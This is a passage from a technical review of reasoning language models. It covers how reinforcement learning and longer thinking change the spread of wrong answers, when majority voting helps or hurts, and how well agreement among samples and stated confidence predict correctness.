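In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing on AIME problems. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions from several leading models and merged steps with the same meaning to build a tree of possible approaches to each problem. They then took models that had only learned to imitate solutions and compared them before and after reinforcement learning. From each of 200 points in the trees, they sampled 128 continuations and grouped them by meaning.

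Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different continuations by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Gemma-3-12B. The share of continuations in the most common group rose by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively. These changes were modest, but they weren't limited to wording. In separate tests on four model families, the trained models also had stronger preferences between mathematically different next steps.

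A maze experiment shows the narrowing more clearly. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of 500 mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% afterwards. When the researchers blocked all moves into walls, the original model solved 62.6% and the trained one only 39.2%. The trained model had learned to avoid illegal moves, but it explored fewer of the legal routes.

The same training also made models better at changing course. At dead ends in the mazes, Qwen3-8B's probability of turning back rose from under 1% to 15%. On mathematics problems, the trained models recovered more often after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step. Training may therefore make chains more alike at the start but also make it easier to recover from a bad start. These effects would push the collision index in opposite directions.

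Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that most of the narrowing happens at the start of a solution. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution. During one training run, accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. The model's probabilities changed 16 times more per token before the first arithmetic operation than after it.

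The model could still use some of the openings it had stopped choosing. When Zhou and Li supplied a rarely chosen first number and operation, it completed a solution of that type 21% of the time, compared with under 2% when it chose its own opening. In a second training run, the rate rose less, from 10% to 19%.

If training makes most chains open in the same way, and that opening is wrong for a particular question, many samples could end in the same mistake. Neither study tested whether a shared wrong opening leads to a shared wrong answer. Zhou and Li counted valid solutions, while Saha and colleagues built their trees from correct solutions and sampled next steps, not final answers. Fewer routes needn't mean fewer different wrong answers, because several routes can lead to the same wrong answer and a single route can lead to more than one.

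Studies of final answers give more direct evidence, but they don't measure wrong answers separately. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), reinforcement learning lowered answer entropy in every comparison. For one model, entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 as accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and part of that fall reflects the higher accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, after training, a Qwen mathematics model gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its wrong responses. This suggests that the model had become more confident in its mistakes, but different chains could still lead to different wrong answers, each with high confidence.

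The kind of reward used in training probably affects whether errors concentrate on one answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for being certain without checking its answers. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. A reward for correct answers wouldn't directly reinforce a wrong one, so any effect on errors would have to come from habits that the model learned by getting other questions right.

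Training also can't fully explain Althoubi's result, because both Qwen3 modes use the same weights. It could contribute if it narrowed the range of answers more in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### What scatters answers

Long chains can also spread errors out, because each step is another chance to slip. If every step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected slip, 82% of chains get through 20 steps without one, but only 37% get through 100. In the trap example, this would raise the share of slips again and bring the collision index back down. It would also fit Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer attempts at a question are less consistent than shorter ones.

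Whether slips build up like this depends on how well the model corrects them. More variation in the steps doesn't always lead to more variation in the answers. In *The Invisible Leash*, some models chose tokens more randomly after reinforcement learning, yet their final answers became more concentrated.

Frequent changes of approach could also scatter answers. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe "underthinking", in which a model drops a promising approach before finishing it. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview began a geometry problem correctly by recognizing two ellipses. It then used about 7,270 more tokens on other approaches, 25 in all, and ended with a guess.

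In the models tested, wrong responses contained on average 418% more changes of approach than correct ones. Much of that difference may come from difficulty, since the models also switched more on harder problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found the same two patterns and notes that switching is useful when an approach has failed.

Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that would have led to the correct answer. This figure is probably too high, because the two language models that judged the approaches wrongly accepted about 18% of the incorrect ones in a check. If a response contained ten incorrect approaches and the judging mistakes were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 87%.

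Their decoding experiment is stronger evidence. They made the model less likely to switch approaches by lowering the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each approach. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, but the gains on GPQA-Diamond and the hardest MATH-500 problems were at most 1.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 gained one point on AIME, although it used fewer than half as many switching words. Early switching therefore causes some errors, at least for QwQ. The researchers didn't count which wrong answers the models gave, so a model that abandons several approaches may still fall back on the same guess each time.

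This account can be reconciled with the one in *TuringSpace*, where models kept their first belief too long, because a chain can try several alternatives and then return to its first answer. The tasks also differ. A model that misreads an image may carry the misreading into every approach it tries, while a new approach to a mathematics problem can avoid the original mistake.

### Telling the explanations apart

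The explanations predict different changes when the same model thinks longer about the same questions:

| Main effect of more thinking | Samples giving the common wrong answer | Samples giving scattered wrong answers | Collision index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model corrects slips | Steady | Fall | Rises |
| Chains keep their early answer | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Slips build up | Steady or fall | Rise | Falls |
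| The model switches approach more often | Steady or fall | Rise | Falls |

Several of these effects could operate at different thinking lengths. A model might first correct its slips, then reach a point where more thinking changes little, and finally make new slips faster than it corrects them. The collision index would then rise, level off and fall. The table omits narrower training because that explanation predicts a difference between models at the same budget, not a particular change as the budget grows.

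No published experiment appears to have tested any of these explanations by changing the proposed mechanism and counting how often wrong answers matched. Liao and colleagues changed the thinking itself, as did Wang and colleagues, but both teams measured only accuracy. Althoubi did count matching errors, but by comparing runs with the whole thinking mode on and off, which could change slips, early commitment and switching together.

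A branching experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could take the first step from each of twenty independent chains for one question and sample twenty continuations from each step. If early commitment matters most, wrong answers should match within each group of continuations and differ between groups. If later slips or switching matter most, wrong answers should differ even within a group. If the question contains a trap, the same wrong answer should appear after many different first steps.

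Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment while recording the wrong answers would test whether those answers agree more when there is less switching. To test the effect of training, researchers could use the models Saha and colleagues have released from before and after reinforcement learning. Sampling full answers from both, with similar amounts of thinking, would show whether the narrower choice of paths also leads to more matching errors.

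## Does majority voting still work when errors agree?

Majority voting works as long as the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. When errors agree, a wrong answer is more likely to win. Turning on thinking makes errors agree more, but it also makes the correct answer much more common, and the second effect was far larger in Althoubi's experiments. Agreement among errors still hurts voting on the problems that remain difficult, but there are fewer of these problems when thinking is on.

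### What the vote converges on

With enough samples, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing it. The most probable answer therefore wins, even if it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. It might divide the other 60% evenly among three wrong answers, or put all of it on one. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right this often:

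| Number of votes | Errors spread over three answers | All errors on one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 59.9% | 26.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

With three votes, the chance of at least two correct ones is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352 in both cases. If all the errors agree, the correct answer can win only this way. If the errors are spread out, a single correct vote can also tie with two different wrong answers. This happens with probability 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² × 2/3 = 0.288, and the correct answer wins a third of these ties, which adds 0.096.

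*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a question tends to 1 if the correct answer is the most probable and to 0 if a wrong answer is. If a question has $K$ options and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the model needs to be right more than $1/K$ of the time for voting to settle on the correct answer, which is 25% with four options. If all the errors fall on one option, it needs to be right more than 50% of the time. Between those two thresholds, whether voting helps also depends on how the errors are distributed.

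Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, prove that for a given number of correct samples, majority voting does worst when all the errors agree and best when they are spread as evenly as possible. In their example, eight of 20 stored answers are correct, and the vote uses nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers all agree, and 97.8% if they all differ.

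For three votes, the effect of the errors depends only on the collision index, $C$. If $p$ is the model's accuracy on a question, the same calculation as above gives

$$\text{Gain from three votes} = p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,p-(1-p)\,C\,\bigr].$$

Three votes therefore beat one if $C$ is below $p/(1-p)$, or equivalently if $p$ is above $C/(1+C)$. Qwen3-8B's average collision index was 0.374 with thinking off and 0.457 with thinking on, across the MATH-500 problems it repeatedly got wrong in both modes. If every problem had the average index, the accuracy needed for voting to help would rise from 27% to 31%. This fairly small change would matter only for problems on which the model's accuracy is between those two values.

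With many votes, the correct answer wins in the limit only if the most common wrong answer's share of the errors, $s_{\max}$, is below $p/(1-p)$. Since $C$ is never larger than $s_{\max}$, a few votes can help on a question where many votes hurt. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one wrong answer 45% and another 15%. Then $C$ is 0.625, just under the threshold of 0.667, and three votes raise accuracy slightly, to 40.6%. But $s_{\max}$ is 0.75, which is above the threshold, so accuracy approaches zero as the number of votes grows.

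A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all errors on it agree. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked models whether the final answer in a worked solution was right. When the solutions contained unusual steps, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy was 76.3% with a single answer and 32.0% with a majority vote over seven answers. Mazdarani and Toxtli explain that voting reinforces a mistake that a model makes consistently.

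This is true in general, but it can't explain a fall that large. If single samples are right 76.3% of the time on average, their error rate is 23.7%. The vote tends towards the wrong answer only on questions where samples are wrong at least half the time, and at most 47.4% of questions can have an error rate that high. Voting alone therefore can't push accuracy below 52.6%. The single answers came from deterministic decoding and the seven votes from random sampling, so the sampled answers must have been much less accurate even before voting.

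### How voting can hurt most questions and raise the average

For each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote among 64. The study tested two small non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with at least 64 samples per question.

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions (56.6% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama), but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

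Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains on individual questions can be larger than the losses. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, it is right 20% of the time and one wrong answer is more common than the right one. On the other four, it is right 55% of the time. Its average accuracy with one sample is 34%. With many votes, it gets the first six wrong and the other four right, so its average rises to 40%.

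On a four-option question, voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points, because the correct answer wins the vote whenever the model gives it more than half the time. Voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points if the correct answer leads with just over a quarter of the samples. Bahuguna's results come close to these limits. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

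The share of questions that voting hurts can overstate the harm, because it counts a fall in accuracy from 5% to zero the same as a fall of 47 points. It is also close to the share of questions that the vote gets wrong, which was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama. When the vote is wrong on a question that the model sometimes answers correctly, voting has usually removed that chance of a correct answer. The high rates therefore mostly reflect how hard the test was for these models, and a more accurate model should have a lower rate.

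Llama's result is less surprising, as Bahuguna acknowledges, because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model's favourite option had no relation to the truth, that option would be wrong on about three questions in four, and voting would hurt on nearly all of those. Qwen is the better example, but the 95% interval for the share of questions on which voting hurts is 49.5% to 63.6%, so the evidence that this share is a majority is not quite conclusive.

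Average accuracy can also change direction as the number of votes grows, so an early gain from voting doesn't guarantee that more votes will help. In Liu's example with two possible answers, a model is right 90% of the time on 70% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 75% with one vote and about 79% with five, but then declines towards 70% as more votes are added. A few votes are enough to correct most errors on the easier questions, while the majority takes more votes to settle on the wrong answer on the harder ones.

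### Trying to improve on a plain vote

In Bahuguna's study, choosing the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the same samples determined both the choice and the score. Bahuguna estimates that the achievable gain over a single sample is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

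The study tested rules meant to capture some of this gain without using the correct answers. One rule drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it used a vote of 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always using 64 votes. A second rule, based on the average uncertainty of the tokens in four samples, did no better.

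These rules were limited because they could select only between a small vote and a large one, and a wrong answer that clearly leads will probably win both. Neither rule could select a single sample, which is usually the best option when the most common answer is wrong. The first rule did save computation, using about 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

Another approach is to weight some samples more than others. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six methods each used one signal, such as the length of the response or the probability of its tokens, and the seventh used a learned combination of all six. None was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce up to 14.

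Weighted and plain voting made the same decision in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. They agreed so often partly because a large majority is hard to overturn. If six of eight samples agree, the other two need an average weight more than three times that of the six to win.

So few answers changed that most of the tests could hardly have detected an improvement. The results therefore show that any benefit was small, but they don't rule one out. On average, weighting raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

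Weighting the votes cannot recover a correct answer that appears in none of the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples per question from three reasoning models. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time.

### Why voting seemed less useful with thinking on

If thinking makes errors agree more, voting should help reasoning models less. Althoubi's results on MATH-500 seem at first to confirm this. Taking a majority vote over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four models with thinking and 3.5 points for the four without it.

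But the models with thinking had much less room to improve. They were already right about 95% to 96% of the time, so even a perfect method could have gained them only 4 or 5 points. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the gap between the single-sample accuracy and 100%. Here are the results for Qwen3:

| Model and mode | One sample | Vote of eight | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
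| 8B, thinking on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 8B, thinking off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 32B, thinking on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 32B, thinking off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |

Across all eight models, the average share was 25.0% with thinking and 24.9% without it. The raw gains differed threefold because the room to improve differed.

The match is less exact than it looks, because a gain of 1.6 points is only eight problems and the single-sample column seems to use just one answer per problem. If the average accuracy of all eight samples is the starting point instead, the shares become 21% for the models with thinking and 23% for those without it, which supports the same conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, however, the shares become 16% with thinking on and 32% with it off. Voting may have helped this model less with thinking on, but the 16% corresponds to only three or four problems.

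On the other four benchmarks, voting helped models slightly more with thinking (3.9 points) than without it (3.7 points). The difference was largest on AIME, where voting added 9.2 points with thinking and 4.7 without. This is likely because the models without thinking answered only about one AIME sample in five correctly, so the correct answer was seldom common enough to win.

Concentrated errors could still make voting less effective despite the equal shares. The possible gain includes problems that a model never gets right, and voting can't help on those however the errors are distributed. Any such effect has to be measured on problems where the distribution of errors can change the result of the vote.

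### Fewer problems at risk, but harder ones to rescue

If at least five of eight samples are correct, the correct answer always wins the vote, and if four are correct, it can at worst tie. The distribution of errors therefore matters mainly when three or fewer are correct. Althoubi calls these problems the "danger zone" and includes the ones that a model never gets right. This table gives their share of each benchmark:

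| Benchmark | 8B, thinking on | 8B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 3.4% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 17.0% | 79.8% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 6.0% | 30.5% | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.9% | 47.0% | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.0% | 21.4% | 11.4% | 18.6% |

The average share is 13.6% with thinking on and 36.9% with it off, a factor of 2.7. All ten reductions are statistically significant, which makes this much firmer evidence than the individual rises in the collision index. However, AIME strongly affects the average. Without it, the factor is about 2.0, and on the two multiple-choice tests it is only about 1.4.

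Gui and colleagues provide independent evidence that the distribution of errors matters less when a model thinks more. They tested gpt-oss-20b at three effort levels on SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. From the numbers of correct and invalid answers, they calculated how much the distribution of errors could change the accuracy of a nine-vote majority. The range was 14.0 percentage points at low effort, 12.2 at medium and 9.9 at high. So even completely concentrated errors could lower the vote's accuracy less at high effort than at low effort.

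Their results also suggest that reasoning models' errors are still scattered enough for voting to help. They measured how often the correct answer won a vote of nine and how often it got more than half of the votes. If every vote were valid and all errors agreed, the two figures would be the same. Across 24 model configurations and several benchmarks, the first figure was typically 5.8 points higher. Invalid answers may account for some of that difference, because they let the correct answer win with fewer than half of the nine votes. On SuperGPQA, going from nine votes to 17 raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

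Concentrated errors should hurt majority voting in the danger zone, where a model gave one to three correct answers out of eight. Althoubi calculated how often the vote was still right on these problems. This "rescue rate" was 0.098 for the models with thinking and 0.144 for those without it. As expected, the rate was lower with thinking for both Qwen3 models, at 0.067 against 0.130 for 8B and 0.149 against 0.201 for 32B.

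The statistical support is weak. The model with thinking had the lower rate in 13 of 16 pairings (p = 0.10). Each model with thinking had only 47 to 107 such problems because it got most of the others right. Althoubi describes the result as consistent with errors concentrating, not as confirmation that they do.

The mix of problems could also explain some of the difference. Qwen3-8B's danger zone contains about 70 AIME problems and 93 GPQA-Diamond problems with thinking off, but about 15 and 67 with thinking on. Wrong answers agree much more on GPQA-Diamond, so the overall rescue rate could fall even if it stayed the same on each benchmark. Comparisons within a single benchmark avoid this, but only four had at least ten suitable problems in both modes. The rate was lower with thinking on in three of the four, which is very weak evidence (p = 0.31).

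The rescue rate also depends on the number of correct samples. A correct answer with three of the eight votes can win outright if no wrong answer has more than two. With only one vote, it can at best tie with seven other answers. If the models with thinking more often had just one correct sample on a problem, their rescue rate would be lower even if their errors were no more concentrated. A better test would compare problems from the same benchmark with the same number of correct samples.

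Even if concentration caused the whole difference, it would have little effect on accuracy. If the models with thinking had rescued problems at the higher rate of 0.144, each would have got between two and five more right out of 1,171, less than half a percentage point. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy per sample from about 70% to 85% on the same problems.

Thinking was also a better use of tokens than voting. On MATH-500, one answer from Qwen3-8B with thinking on took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. Eight answers with thinking off took about 9,600 tokens, and their majority vote was right 89.4% of the time. Voting over eight answers with thinking on added at most 1.6 points and used about 37,000 more tokens per problem than a single answer.

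## How should agreement and stated confidence be read?

Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the model rarely repeats the same mistake. With thinking on, agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones well, though perhaps slightly less well than with thinking off. Thinking usually makes a model's stated confidence more accurate on average, but it can make the model more confident in the mistakes it still makes.

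### What a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of questions, and all its samples agree on 90% of those. Unanimous right answers then make up 72% of the set. If the model is also unanimous on 2% of the questions it gets wrong, unanimous wrong answers make up 0.4% of the set, and a unanimous answer is right about 99% of the time (72/72.4). If it is unanimous on 50% of the questions it gets wrong, unanimous wrong answers make up 10% of the set, and a unanimous answer is right about 88% of the time (72/82).

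Both models are 80% accurate and differ only in how concentrated their errors are. A user who doesn't have the correct answers would see the second model's answers agree with each other more often (on 82% of questions instead of 72%) and might well trust it more.

Let $a$ be the share of questions the model gets right, $u$ the share of those on which it is unanimous, and $w$ the share of its wrong questions on which it is unanimous. The odds that a unanimous answer is right are

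$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{u}{w}.$$

The first factor is the odds before taking agreement into account, here 4 to 1. Unanimity multiplies them by $u/w$, which is 45 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. If a model's answers were unanimous as often when wrong as when right, unanimity would leave the odds unchanged.

Real models can differ a lot in how reliable their unanimous answers are. On the financial questions in *Confidently Wrong*, Qwen3-8B was right 69.9% of the time and unanimously wrong 19% of the time. Even if all its right answers were unanimous, a unanimous answer would be right at most 69.9/88.9 = 79% of the time. The same maximum for Llama-3.1-8B is 92%.

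### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

Tan and colleagues tested how well agreement detects self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. They measured agreement with semantic entropy, which groups sampled replies by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. In one test set, which also included right answers, all the errors were self-consistent. Another contained the same number of errors, but these varied between samples.

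The method's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The low AUROC figures almost follow from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has zero entropy, the most confident score possible, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. If the detector used the same samples and grouping that defined the errors, its AUROC could not exceed 0.5. Two of the eight figures are slightly above 0.5, so the samples or grouping probably differed somewhat.

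How much this matters depends on how many errors are self-consistent. If the two AUROCs for Llama applied generally, a model's overall AUROC would be about 0.83 when one in eight of its errors was self-consistent, and about 0.60 when two in three were. On the financial questions, roughly one in eight of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and two in three of Qwen3-8B's were unanimous.

Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, but they still detected some. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.63, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity had 0.79. Adding the internal activity of a second model as it read the same answer raised the AUROC to 0.87. A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent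 errors.

### High agreement on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate computer science course sampled GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. Here are the results on GPQA-Diamond, where "high agreement" means that at least 80% of samples gave the same answer:

| Model and prompt | Questions with high agreement | Majority right, all questions | Majority right, high agreement |
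| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct answer | 59% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its high-agreement answers were right only 52% of the time, about four percentage points above its overall accuracy of 48%. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 14 points. Writing out the reasoning made high agreement a better sign of accuracy in this comparison, although the improvement in the overall correlation between agreement and accuracy was borderline.

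There is no record of the exact model versions, and the participants wrote their own prompts. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions, recording the model versions and using one fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often than GPT-4.1-mini, and both were right 48% of the time.

Rewording the prompt often failed to expose these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement for every participant who ran the question.

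Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. A smaller check on Claude models adds to this suspicion, because Claude Opus 4.7 was right on only 58% of 48 questions, which is low for such a recent model. In Althoubi's experiment, the much older Qwen3-32B got at least half its samples right on about 73% of GPQA-Diamond. The 48 questions might be unusually hard, but the answer key or the data processing could also contain errors. When agreement was high, Opus was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. These Claude models reason internally, while the GPT-4.1 models do not, so the check is some evidence that the problem extends to reasoning models.

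Another test shuffled the answer options to check whether the models agreed on an answer or only on a letter. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer under all three orders on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 35%. Part of the agreement therefore came from the position of the options. Users can detect this only if they shuffle the options between samples, so that a preference for one letter produces different answers.

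The shuffle also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which is harder to explain. The right answers were already spread evenly over the four letters, so a preference for some letters shouldn't lower accuracy much when the options move. With 48 questions, much of the drop could be noise. A mistake in tracking where the options moved could also have caused it, and would make the answers look less stable than they were.

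Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. On the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, but their usual choices of letters would lead to only about five matches. This is compatible with the low overlap of 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because that figure also includes questions the second model got right, and their questions had more possible wrong answers. A second model catches many repeated errors, but if it agrees with the first, both may share a misconception.

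### Agreement when thinking is on

Althoubi measured how well agreement among eight samples separates right answers from wrong ones in the two modes of Qwen3. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | MATH-500, thinking on | MATH-500, thinking off | Other four benchmarks, on | Other four benchmarks, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.893 |

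Agreement worked slightly less well with thinking on in all four comparisons, as one would expect if errors are more concentrated. But the evidence for a difference is weak. Agreement worked better with thinking off on only three of the five benchmarks, and the difference wasn't clear on any of them. When Althoubi compared all eight models instead of the two modes of Qwen3, agreement worked very slightly better for the reasoning models.

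Agreement is a strong signal of correctness even with thinking on, with an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.94. The entropy of the eight answers, which is closely related to agreement, also worked well. Its average AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model.

A lower AUROC doesn't mean that a unanimous answer is less trustworthy, because thinking also makes the model right more often. Here is an invented example in which the only signal is whether the samples are unanimous, so the AUROC is $(1+u-w)/2$:

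| | Accuracy | Unanimous when right | Unanimous when wrong | AUROC | Unanimous answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | 60% | 70% | 10% | 0.80 | 91% |
| Thinking on | 85% | 95% | 40% | 0.78 | 93% |

The model is four times as likely to be unanimous when wrong, and the AUROC falls, but a unanimous answer is still slightly more likely to be right. The last column matters more than the AUROC to a user deciding whether to trust one answer.

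Multiple-choice tests also limit how high the AUROC can go, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. If $c$ is the chance of guessing right and $a$ is the model's accuracy, then $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$. The best possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

The first term is the share of right answers that came from knowledge, which a perfect signal would always rank above the wrong ones. The second is the share that came from guessing, which would rank above wrong guesses half the time. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond answers that Althoubi could score, so $K$ is 0.18 and the ceiling is about 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is much closer to this ceiling than to 1.

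Guessing doesn't explain why agreement worked less well with thinking on. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B's ceiling was higher with thinking on (0.927 against 0.876), yet agreement's AUROC was higher with thinking off.

### Signals inside a single response

Measuring agreement requires several samples, so a signal from one response would take less compute. One candidate is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer. In a reasoning model, this probability may be of little use for judging correctness, because a finished chain of thought nearly determines the answer whether or not the reasoning was sound.

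Althoubi combined six signals, including agreement, in a formula fitted to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer-token probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi takes this to mean that a higher probability predicts a right answer with thinking off and a wrong one with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B, however, both weights were negative.

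This reading goes a little too far, because a weight in a combined formula reflects what a signal adds once the other five are known. Answer-token probability could be higher for right answers overall and still get a negative weight if agreement already provides the same useful information. The result is a good reason to check the probability for the particular model and mode before using it as a confidence score, but it doesn't establish that a high probability is a bad sign on its own.

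Response length predicted correctness better on open-ended mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, shorter responses were more likely to be right, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, and reasoning models did not differ from the others. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROCs were 0.52 to 0.80. Counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.47 once Althoubi controlled for length, so the count had mostly reflected how long the response was.

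On benchmarks not used to fit the formula, combining the six signals did no better on average than agreement alone. This is consistent with the finding that weighting votes by confidence hardly improves majority voting. A formula fitted to one family of models can also give misleading confidence levels for another. On Olmo's answers, the formula fitted to Gemma had 3.5 times the calibration error of the one fitted to Olmo.

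### Confidence stated in words

Users can also ask a model how confident it is. The model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy: about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that states 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but if half its answers are wrong, it is badly overconfident.

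There is good evidence that reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, AUROC and the Brier score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong).

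Six of those comparisons are doubtful because the published results for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, which looks like a copying error. Without those six, the count is 27 of 30, still a clear majority, but none of the remaining comparisons uses the same weights with thinking on and off.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25). Yoon and colleagues also stopped chains at different points and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level. Reasoning models generally became better calibrated as their chains went on, while their accuracy hardly changed.

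Exploring alternatives seems to matter more for calibration than the length of the reasoning does. When researchers removed alternatives and backtracking from one model's reasoning chains, its expected calibration error (ECE) on general-knowledge questions rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Adding "Wait" to make models continue reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further.

Higher effort levels can help too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions at three effort levels. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The improvement may partly reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration. A model that always stated its exact average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated throughout, yet its Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.16 as its accuracy rose from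 60% to 80%. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning also reduced overconfidence on tasks with several correct solutions.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when more thinking improves calibration. The study tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of thinking. Between the lowest and highest levels, average accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE increased. Zhao and colleagues found that some models answer more SimpleQA questions at higher effort without any gain in knowledge, which suggests similar overconfidence.

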